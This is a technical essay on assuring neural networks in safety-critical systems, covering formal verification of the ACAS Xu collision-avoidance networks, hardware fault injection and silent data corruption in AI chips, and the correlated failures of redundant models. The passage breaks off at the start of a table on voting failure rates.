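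The remedy is to split the problem into two cases by the sign of a neuron's input. If x is between 0 and 1, then a is between 0 and 1 and b is 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and b is between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the property.

Splitting on a neuron with an uncertain sign can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network.

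It therefore helps to tighten the bounds before splitting. One way is to bound each neuron with a sloping line instead of a fixed number. When x is between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 1 because the x terms cancel, which proves the property without splitting. In a deep network, the lines fit less well and the slack builds up from layer to layer, so some splitting is usually still necessary.

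Intervals and sloping lines are forms of abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains all of them. If the simpler shape satisfies the property, so does the network. Otherwise, the method alone can't determine whether the network satisfies it.

### Reluplex

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, meaning an input within the property's limits that produces a forbidden output. It proves the property by showing that no such input exists.

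Reluplex's search builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. A network is linear except for its ReLUs, so Reluplex uses separate variables for the values before and after each ReLU, and temporarily allows these values not to satisfy the ReLU function.

In the example above, Reluplex would look for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y at least 1.5. It could start by setting both y and a to 1.5, but then x would have to be 1.5, which is out of range. Reducing x to 1 makes a equal to 1, so b must be 0.5 to keep y at 1.5. But −x is now −1, so b should be 0, and each further repair breaks another constraint. After five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits into two cases by the sign of its input. Both cases lead to a contradiction, as they did by hand, so there is no counterexample.

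Katz and colleagues found that, by putting off the splits, Reluplex often had to split on only about 10% of the neurons before the bounds settled the signs of all the others. Earlier verification tools had handled networks with 10 or 20 hidden neurons, while each ACAS Xu network has 300. On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all of them, and the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

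These were the results for the ten properties in 2017:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, false on 35 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all |
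| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The right advisory in one particular region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took a total of 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours, or 2.7 hours per network. Property 7 was hard because it covers the entire input range of its network.

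The counterexample to property 8 exposed a fault in the network, whose output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it.

### What the tools can do now

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition, run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. A tool settles a problem if it proves the property or finds a counterexample within the time limit.

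The competition included the ten ACAS Xu properties, with the first four now applied to all 45 networks, making 186 problems. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 problems and was false in 47. All three tools settled property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. One of them, PyRAT, proved property 1 in under three seconds on every network.

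The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Its results varied a lot from one set of problems to another:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
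| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, which leaves most neurons with a fixed sign. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and their proposers had removed the problems that were easy to prove. These transformers also classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN settled 36 traffic-sign problems, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

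The solve rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a proof would succeed on a new product. Most of the properties for image networks are also only local.

The verifier can have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody has refuted these proofs, but the proposers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, so this set is bad at exposing false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second overall and had no wrong answers. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. That would be a big improvement for certification, because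 an assessor would have to trust only the checker.

### Is it the right property?

Property 2 was false on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues reported that this was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can have the worst score even when the intruder is far away. By this reasoning, the mistake was in the property. That may well be correct, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the property was wrong or the requirement was relaxed because the networks failed it.

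A proved property can also matter less for safety than it seems to. In property 3, the drone flies at at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at at least 960, so they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. From 1,800 feet away, they meet in less than a second. Even if the drone began a strong turn immediately, it would move only about 22 feet sideways by then. The proof rules out a terrible advisory, but at a distance where a good one would hardly help. Property 3 does not cover whether the network gives the right advisory ten or twenty seconds earlier, which matters more.

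It also covers only about one part in 40 million of the input space, calculated by dividing the product of its five ranges by the product of the full input ranges. This shows how much a list of proved properties can leave out, though it doesn't measure importance, since head-on encounters matter more than most.

### From one advisory to a whole flight

These proofs concern one calculation by one network. In flight, the system recalculates every second as the drone turns and the situation changes, often with a different network because the previous advisory has changed. A sequence of advisories could steer the drone back and forth into a collision even if each one looks sensible. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

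This is the reachability problem from ISO/IEC 24029. A verifier can start with a box of possible positions, work out which advisories the network might give there, calculate where the aircraft could be a second later, and repeat. The box tends to grow with each step, and the verifier has to follow both advisories wherever two are possible. The proof doesn't apply if the intruder turns more sharply than the verifier's model allows.

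A proof applies to the numbers that the network receives, which may differ from the true distance and direction because of sensor error. ACAS Xu allows for this by scoring the advisories in several possible situations, weighting each situation by its probability, and choosing the advisory with the best average score. But a property that holds in each situation can fail once the scores are averaged.

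As a made-up example, suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly left or slightly right of straight ahead. If it is on the left, the scores are 2 for "clear of conflict", 1 for a right turn and 5 for a left turn. If it is on the right, they are 2, 5 and 1. The system chooses the lowest score, so it would not choose "clear of conflict" if it knew which side the intruder was on. But the averages are 2, 3 and 3, so it would output "clear of conflict" with an aircraft almost straight ahead. A proof that the network satisfies property 3 does not rule this out, so engineers would also have to verify the averaging step.

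### Rounding

Proofs about networks usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. The result of a long sum can also depend on the order of the additions, so two computers may get slightly different outputs from the same network.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate proofs in practice. They developed an efficient search for inputs that violate a verifier's robustness claim, and a way to construct networks that make another kind of verifier give wrong results. The violations they found were close to artificial inputs, not to the original test images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations for unaltered test images, within the distance the certificate was supposed to cover.

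Reluplex has the same weakness. It uses rounded arithmetic for speed and regularly checks how much rounding error has accumulated, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee a correct result.

Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke a limit, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. For 2026, the organisers required inputs to respect the limits exactly and checked the outputs with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that a different version could still change the verdict on a borderline case. Running the network on a flight computer could also change it.

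This gap seems the easiest to close. Engineers can bound the worst possible rounding error and prove the property with a margin larger than that bound. PyRAT, for example, already accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the margin has to reflect the arithmetic of the onboard computer, and the proof depends on the chip storing and multiplying the numbers correctly.

### Keeping part of the table

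Damour and colleagues (2021), a team that included Airbus engineers, objected in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that the ten properties have no explicit link to the technical standard for ACAS Xu and are not enough for certification. They instead used the table itself as the specification for their proofs.

The method divides the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. Within a box, an advisory counts as correct if the table gives it at one of the corners. A verifier then tries to prove that the network never outputs any other advisory in that box. If the proof fails, the flight computer keeps that piece of the table. In flight, a runtime monitor works out which box the drone is in and uses the stored piece of the table if there is one, and the network otherwise.

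The team first ran a fast abstract-interpretation tool on every box, which took about 15 minutes. They then used Reluplex and a similar solver on the boxes still undecided, which took 48 to 63 hours depending on the network.

With the older network design, the pieces the computer had to keep took up 974 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,000 of the 304,000 boxes, or 13%. Two new designs reduced this to about 4 kB, or roughly 170 boxes. Damour and colleagues trained these networks to memorise the whole table. Engineers normally avoid this because a network that memorises its examples often does badly on new ones, but here the table contains every case that matters.

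The results cover only aircraft at the same altitude, flying at one fixed pair of speeds. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, but this is not a proof. Covering all speeds would take 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many as for the fixed pair. At the same pace, the slow stage alone would take at least eight months on one machine. The full computation is feasible with many machines or with today's faster verifiers.

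The hybrid inherits any mistakes in the table, but it can also reuse much of the evidence that the table is safe, including evidence about whole encounters, because its advisories always match a nearby entry. A follow-up paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, describes how such evidence could be combined into an argument for the aviation standard now in preparation.

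This seems the most convincing use of formal verification on ACAS Xu, because a failed proof means using only a little more memory. But it requires a trusted answer for every situation. ACAS Xu has one because its networks are compressed copies of a table, and no such table exists for a network that recognises pedestrians.

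## Hardware faults in AI chips: fault injection experiments

A proof about a network assumes that the chip stores the weights and does the arithmetic correctly, but chips sometimes fail at either task. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in memory, and a worn circuit can make a multiplier return the wrong product. Most of these errors don't change the network's answer, because each neuron adds up many numbers and a small mistake in one of them rarely matters. Others can make the network classify a truck as a bird. Engineers use fault injection to estimate how often hardware errors change the answer.

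### Which faults to inject

A fault model for a chip usually includes some of these faults:

| Fault | Location | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in memory | One cell that holds a weight or an intermediate result | Until the chip writes a new value |
| Bit flip in the datapath | The circuits that multiply and add | One calculation |
| Multiple bit flips | Several cells or circuits at once | As for single flips |
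| Stuck-at fault | A cell or wire that always reads 0, or always reads 1 | Permanent |
| Intermittent fault | A weak circuit | Comes and goes with heat, load or voltage |
| Control-logic fault | The circuits that decide which data go where | One clock cycle to permanent |

Chip engineers state failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) estimates about 20 bit flips per billion hours for each megabit of memory on a 16-nanometre chip.

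Most studies inject one bit flip per run. Rahman, Laskar and Li (2024), in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference*, justify this by noting that a run is short compared with the time between flips. They also cite experiments in which multiple flips corrupted a program's output about as often as single ones. Many studies inject no faults into control logic, so they can miss faults that make a chip hang.

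### One bit in one weight

Networks often store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The exponent bits encode a whole number E, and the size of the weight is 2^(E − 127) multiplied by a number between 1 and 2 that the mantissa encodes. For a weight of 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the mantissa bits are all 0. The effect of a flip depends enormously on which bit it hits:

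| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2⁻⁶⁵, which is practically zero |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all weights in a typical network. Flipping it therefore makes the weight enormous, and the neuron's sum becomes far larger in magnitude than the others in its layer. The error may still do no harm, because a ReLU replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. If the bit is stuck at 0, these weights don't change, because the bit was already 0.

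A number format with a smaller range limits the damage a bit flip can do. In an 8-bit integer, for example, one flip can move the value by no more than about half the range. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit formats with a fixed binary point, using the image classifier AlexNet. With 21 bits for the integer part, 7.19% of datapath flips changed the network's top answer. With five, the share was 240 times lower, at about 0.03%.

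### How a campaign works

A fault injection campaign repeats a simple loop:

1. Run the network without faults on a set of test inputs and record its answers. This is the golden run.
2. Pick a fault from the fault model, usually at random, and inject it.
3. Run the same inputs again and compare the answers with the golden run.
4. Classify the outcome, remove the fault and go back to step 2.

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, call a fault masked if the output does not change. It is safe if the network's confidence in its top answer changes by less than 5%, and unsafe if the confidence changes by more or the top answer is different. Other studies add a category for crashes and hangs. Silent data corruption, in which a hardware error changes a result without raising any alarm, is more worrying than a crash, which the rest of the system can detect.

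The golden run can itself be wrong. If a network misses a pedestrian both with and without the fault, the fault counts as masked. A campaign therefore measures only the errors that hardware faults add to those the network already makes.

It is rarely possible to inject every fault. One layer of a small digit classifier in the study by Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues has 3.2 million weights of 32 bits. Each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, which makes 205 million possible faults. Researchers take a random sample instead and calculate its size as follows:

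n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The expected share of faults that cause a failure is p, which researchers set to 0.5 if they don't know it, because this gives the largest sample. When N is very large, the formula approaches

n ≈ t² × p × (1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,604

About 9,600 injections are therefore enough for a margin of one percentage point, whether the layer has five million possible faults or 300 million. That margin is a worst case, and it shrinks to about a tenth of a point if only 0.3% of the injections cause a failure. If none do, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate.

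But the formula accounts for the choice of faults, not of test inputs. To save computing time, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues used only 37 images of digits for the classifier and seven photographs for an object detector. One of the seven, a crowded scene with several horses, was far more vulnerable than the others to faults in the first layer. The detector's results could therefore differ considerably with another seven photographs.

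A sample that is large enough for a whole network can be too small to assess its individual layers. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, tested this by injecting every possible stuck-at fault into the weights of two networks. The campaigns covered 17 million and 141 million faults and took 37 and 54 days, respectively. For the smaller network, the sample-size formula gives about 16,600 faults at 99% confidence, but only 27 of those fall in the first layer, too few to help decide which layer to protect. Sampling each bit position in each layer separately, with more injections for the bits whose flips change the weights most, reduced the average error per layer to 0.08 percentage points and required injecting only 1.2% of all possible faults.

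### From bit flips to a failure rate

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether an unprotected AI chip could meet the requirements for a self-driving car. They had no access to the circuit designs of commercial chips, so they modified a software simulator and matched each line of its code to a part of the hardware. They injected 3,000 faults into each component while the simulator ran four image classifiers. For the memory, they modelled the research chip Eyeriss, scaling up its published specifications to 16-nanometre technology.

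A component's failure rate is the raw rate of bit flips per megabit, multiplied by the component's size and by the share of flips that change the network's top answer. For example, the main buffer of the scaled-up chip holds 6.125 megabits. At 20.49 flips per megabit per billion hours, it has about 125 flips per billion hours. When the chip runs ConvNet, 69.7% of these flips change the top answer, giving a failure rate of 87 FIT, compared with 0.16% and 0.2 FIT for AlexNet.

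The four kinds of buffer together contribute about 157 FIT for ConvNet, between 3 and 4 FIT for NiN and AlexNet, and slightly below 3 FIT for CaffeNet. The arithmetic circuits add less than 1 FIT in Eyeriss's number format. Li and colleagues compared these rates with a limit of 10 FIT for the entire chip, taken from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They concluded that an unprotected accelerator can exceed the limit by orders of magnitude.

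That conclusion is based on ConvNet, a five-layer network that sorts small images into ten classes and is not very representative of what a carmaker would use. The other three networks stay below 10 FIT, but the accelerator is only part of the chip, so its share of the allowance is much smaller than 10 FIT. The rate also grows with the amount of memory. With ten times as much unprotected memory and the same share of harmful flips, all four networks would exceed the limit.

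Li and colleagues also noticed that harmful errors usually produce values far outside a layer's normal range. They proposed recording that range in advance, adding a 10% margin, and raising an alarm when a value falls outside it. On average, this caught 92.5% of the harmful faults. However, they did not test the detector on ConvNet, the one network that exceeded 10 FIT, or on the two number formats with the narrowest ranges, because errors in these cases rarely produce extreme values.

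The retrospective *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) lists the original results for NiN and AlexNet alongside those of later studies of image and driving networks. Between about 0.1% and 1.6% of injected faults changed the output, and in the later studies the share was at most about 1%. The range is only a rough guide because the studies used different fault models and number formats, but it suggests that networks mask most transient faults.

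### What ISO 26262 counts

ISO 26262 sorts safety functions into four levels, from A to D. Level D, the strictest, applies to functions such as braking and steering, and sets three numerical targets for the hardware:

- The single-point fault metric must be at least 99%. It is the share of the total failure rate that remains after subtracting faults that can cause a dangerous failure on their own.
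- The latent-fault metric must be at least 90%. It concerns faults that do no harm until a second one occurs and that neither the system nor the driver notices, such as a broken error detector.
- The rate of dangerous failures from random hardware faults must be below 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Suppose a braking computer's hardware has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT. To meet the first target, faults that can cause a dangerous failure on their own may account for at most 10 FIT. Of the other 990 FIT, at most 99 may be latent.

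Fault injection provides the evidence for these calculations. A manufacturer that wants to count masked faults as harmless has to show how many the network masks. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues warn that even a small change to a network, such as updated weights, could change the result. A software update could therefore invalidate a number in the hardware safety case even though the chip is the same.

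All three metrics count only random hardware faults, so they exclude errors the network makes on a fault-free chip, such as missing one pedestrian in ten.

Rahman and colleagues argue that rare hardware faults matter because they cause a different kind of mistake from those networks ordinarily make. Some researchers had questioned whether such faults matter, since networks make so many mistakes anyway. A network's ordinary mistakes tend to be close to the truth, such as classifying a bus as a cab, and a car would brake for either. A bit flip can make the network classify the bus as an albatross. In their experiments, misclassifications from hardware faults were up to four times as likely to be safety-critical as ordinary ones, depending on how they grouped the objects.

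This is a good reason to protect the chip, but a factor of four is small compared to the difference in frequency between ordinary mistakes and bit flips. The standard image classifiers cited are wrong on at least one test image in seven, while a chip that meets the 10 FIT target has at most one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. Ordinary mistakes will probably cause far more accidents than bit flips on such a chip.

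### Injecting faults closer to the hardware

Researchers can inject faults at several levels. The easiest method is to change a weight or an intermediate result in the software that runs the network, with tools such as PyTorchFI and TensorFI. NVBitFI works one level lower and corrupts individual instructions on a graphics processor (GPU). Simulating the circuits is more realistic but very slow, and exposing a real chip to a particle beam is expensive.

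Software injection is popular because it is quick and works for any chip. But a broken multiplier is used in many calculations, and changing one weight does not imitate that. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening Strategies*, tested whether this difference affects the choice of protection. They compared three methods that limit the values inside a network: Ranger, Adaptive Clipper and Swap ReLU6. They first injected stuck-at faults at the instruction level and counted how often each one changed a bit. They then flipped bits in the software at similar rates.

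These were the accuracies of ResNet18, an image classifier, at the higher error rate:

| Protection | No faults | Flips in weights (software) | Stuck-at faults in arithmetic units (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 30.7% | 67.3% |
| Ranger | 88.1% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 84.1% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 72.8% | 30.6% | 71.7% |

Ranger appears to be the best choice when weights are corrupted, but with faulty arithmetic units it is the worst, 25 points below no protection. One possible reason is that its added range checks run on the same faulty circuits. The ranking also differs for other networks. On MobileNetV2, Ranger was the best of the three methods under instruction-level faults, with 68.5% accuracy compared to 34.3% without protection. The study's written results and conclusion are inconsistent about which method is best on MobileNetV2, so the accuracies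 are the safer guide. Software injection also produced no crashes, while up to 47.5% of the register faults in MobileNetV2 caused one.

Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, worked on a real chip. They ran 14 image classifiers on an AMD accelerator built from reconfigurable logic, a kind of chip whose memory defines its circuits. A flipped bit in this configuration memory can rewire the accelerator until someone reloads it. For each network they injected 5,000 such faults, and they ran similar campaigns in software:

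| Effect on 500 test images | Chip configuration | Weights (software) | Intermediate results (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| Only the confidence changed | 0.3% | 50.1% | 58.0% |
| Up to 10% of answers changed | 5.9% | 24.5% | 12.7% |
| More than 10% of answers changed | 6.6% | 25.2% | 6.5% |
| Crash or hang | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection tends to underestimate the impact of faults, but this is true only of faults that have some effect. Among these, about 98% of faults in the chip changed at least one answer or crashed the chip, compared with 50% of faults in weights and 25% in intermediate results. When all injected faults are counted, the order reverses, and the chip has the lowest share of harmful faults, at about 14%.

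The comparison is also not quite fair, because the networks on the chip used 8-bit integers, while those in software used 32-bit floating-point numbers, whose top exponent bit is dangerous to flip. Even so, a quarter of the weight flips changed more than 10% of the answers, which is puzzling because a random flip hits that bit only one time in 32.

Software injection can lead engineers to choose the wrong protection and can miss crashes entirely, though I don't think these two studies show that it is always too optimistic or too pessimistic. A safety case for a particular chip therefore needs at least some injections on that chip.

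### Silent corruption in data centres

Silent data corruption also occurs in data centres, where nobody injects faults. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training its language model Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. If all of Meta's roughly 16,000 GPUs ran throughout, six interruptions correspond to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about 290 FIT per GPU. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 10 FIT target, because an interrupted training run is not a dangerous failure and Meta could count only the corruption it noticed.

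Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using software that made healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference came from the hardware. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three servers made no errors in that test.

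During training from scratch, the loss, the usual measure of progress, was nearly identical on faulty and healthy servers, but the weights drifted apart. Ma and colleagues then trained an existing model further on six question-answering tasks. Most of the models trained on faulty servers did about as well as those from the healthy server, and their answers differed from that server's models no more than if the training data had been reordered. However, a sudden spike in the loss near the end of training left one model with zero accuracy on a task where the healthy server's model scored 91%.

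If a random hardware fault damages the weights during training, it becomes a systematic fault, because every copy of the finished network contains the damage. Rahman and colleagues leave training faults out of their study because developers can check the trained model. That seems reasonable for large errors, such as one that reduces accuracy to zero, but subtler errors are harder to catch because a check can find only the damage that its test inputs trigger.

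Finding the faulty chip is difficult too. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a ByteDance study, reports that the defects often appear as GPUs age, and that a GPU can pass general stress tests and still fail on particular training data. The company's tool therefore replays the exact workload and data that caused the suspected error, and it has dealt with 40 incidents. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that looks for corruption during training, drawing on 35 million GPU-hours of experience.

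Both findings from ByteDance complicate certification. Testing a chip before delivery gives little information about defects that appear with age, and random test data may never trigger a defect that depends on the input.

### Protections and what they cost

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra check bits with the data. A common scheme adds eight bits to every 64, which can correct one flipped bit and detect two. It works well for large memories, but Li and colleagues note that it can add very high overhead to the small buffers inside an accelerator. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues add that it is ineffective against multiple simultaneous errors, which radiation tests have produced. It also cannot detect when a multiplier computes the wrong product and that product is stored correctly.

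**Checksums** can catch wrong products. Networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the column sums of the result have to match a separate, much shorter calculation. For example:

- Multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
- The column sums of the first matrix are (4, 6). Multiplying them by the second matrix gives (62, 72).
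- The column sums of the result are also 62 and 72. If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second sum is 80, and the check fails.

For a matrix with 4,000 rows, this adds only one row of extra multiplication, but in practice the slowdown can be much larger. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a checksum method for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. It slowed training by 7.7% on one small model and 36.7% on another, and barely reduced the lasting damage, partly because they also injected faults outside attention. They were comparing it with their own method, which is a reason for some caution about the result. But Ma and colleagues also found that checksums did not reliably detect the errors on their faulty servers. Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a tolerance, and it can miss errors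 smaller than that.

Clipping replaces extreme values with the edge of the normal range. According to Li and colleagues' retrospective, Ranger made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient to transient faults, with no loss of accuracy and negligible extra computation. The ResNet18 results show that these gains do not extend to every permanent fault. Clipping also can't correct a wrong value that falls within the normal range.

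A related trick makes extreme values less likely. During training, each weight has a gradient, a number that determines how much to adjust it. Gradients are usually tiny, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit makes them enormous. Xia and colleagues multiply all gradients by 2¹⁵ and divide by the same number before adjusting the weights. A gradient of 0.001 becomes about 33, whose top exponent bit is 1, so flipping that bit shrinks it to almost nothing. When they corrupted ten values at a time, this scaling alone removed at least 95% of the lasting damage.

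**Selective duplication** repeats only the calculations in which errors do the most harm. Xia and colleagues found that faults in the first steps of attention barely affect the loss when they occur but do the most lasting damage, so they compute those steps twice and compare the results. Together with gradient scaling and a monitor for abnormal values, this slowed training by 1.7% on one model and 6.8% on the other. When they corrupted 100,000 values at a time, training broke down without protection but ended close to the fault-free result with it.

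The runs were short and used models with at most about a billion parameters. Xia and colleagues injected roughly one fault per training step, whereas Google estimates one event every week or two, so this stress test doesn't estimate reliability in service. The method also assumes that faults are transient, because a permanently broken circuit could make the same mistake twice and produce matching results. Permanent and intermittent faults need their own experiments, such as *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which simulated thousands of permanent GPU faults.

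Hardware designers can also selectively harden the storage elements in arithmetic circuits against particle strikes, though hardened elements take up more area. Li and colleagues calculated that hardening mainly the elements that hold the most dangerous bits could cut the storage elements' failure rate by a factor of 100 while adding 20% to 25% to their area.

In **lockstep** execution, two processors run the same instructions, and a comparator raises an alarm as soon as their outputs differ. This roughly doubles the hardware and doesn't identify which processor is wrong. Adding a third processor allows a majority vote to settle that. Designers often run one processor a few clock cycles behind the other so that a single disturbance in the power supply doesn't corrupt both in the same way.

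Lockstep is the most general of these protections because it works regardless of which bit flips or whether the value looks abnormal. But if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, both processors produce the same wrong output, and detecting the error would require a different model.

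## Redundant models and correlated mistakes

A designer can guard against a network's own mistakes by running several different networks and taking a vote, or by pairing the network with a simpler component that engineers can check. The benefit of either method depends on how often the components go wrong at the same time.

### Two out of three

Suppose three networks classify the same image and the system adopts the majority answer. If each network is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

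3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term is the probability that exactly two networks are wrong, and the second is the probability that all three are. The formula assumes that wrong networks agree with each other, as they must if there are only two possible answers. With p at 1%, the result is about 0.03%, which is 34 times lower than the error rate of one network.

Now suppose that all three networks share a fraction c of their errors, perhaps because they learned from the same badly labelled photographs, and that the other errors are still independent. The majority is then wrong with a probability of roughly

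cp + 3(1 − c)²p²

If the networks share a tenth of their errors, this comes to 0.10% + 0.02% = 0.12%, four times the rate for independent errors.

Shared errors limit the benefit of voting even when each network is very accurate. If each network is wrong only 0.01% of the time and their errors are independent, voting makes the error rate over 3,000 times lower than a single network's. If a tenth of the errors are shared, it is only ten times lower. In general, if a fraction c of the errors is shared, voting can't reduce the error rate by more than a factor of 1/c.

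If missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking for nothing, a car with three redundant networks can brake whenever any one of them reports a pedestrian, rather than waiting for a majority. If their errors are independent, a 1% miss rate for each network falls to one in a million for the combined system, but a 1% false alarm rate rises to almost 3%.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had the same idea long before neural networks became useful. Their method, called N-version programming, takes a vote among separately written programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

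Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar reflections, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

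Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

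Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. The study was limited in that most of the students had less than a year of work experience and the longest program had about a thousand lines. But Knight and Leveson concluded only that a voting system may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that its versions fail independently, not that voting is useless.

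### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this with a simple model. Imagine all the programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program fails on it. Two programmers picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

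P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two models failed independently, the probability of both failing on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability exceeds this by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely, so even models developed separately tend to fail on the same inputs.

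The effect on voting can be drastic. In these made-up cases, a single program always fails on 1% of inputs, but the difficulty is spread differently:

| Share of inputs that are hard | Share of programs that fail on each hard input | Failure rate of one program | Failure rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
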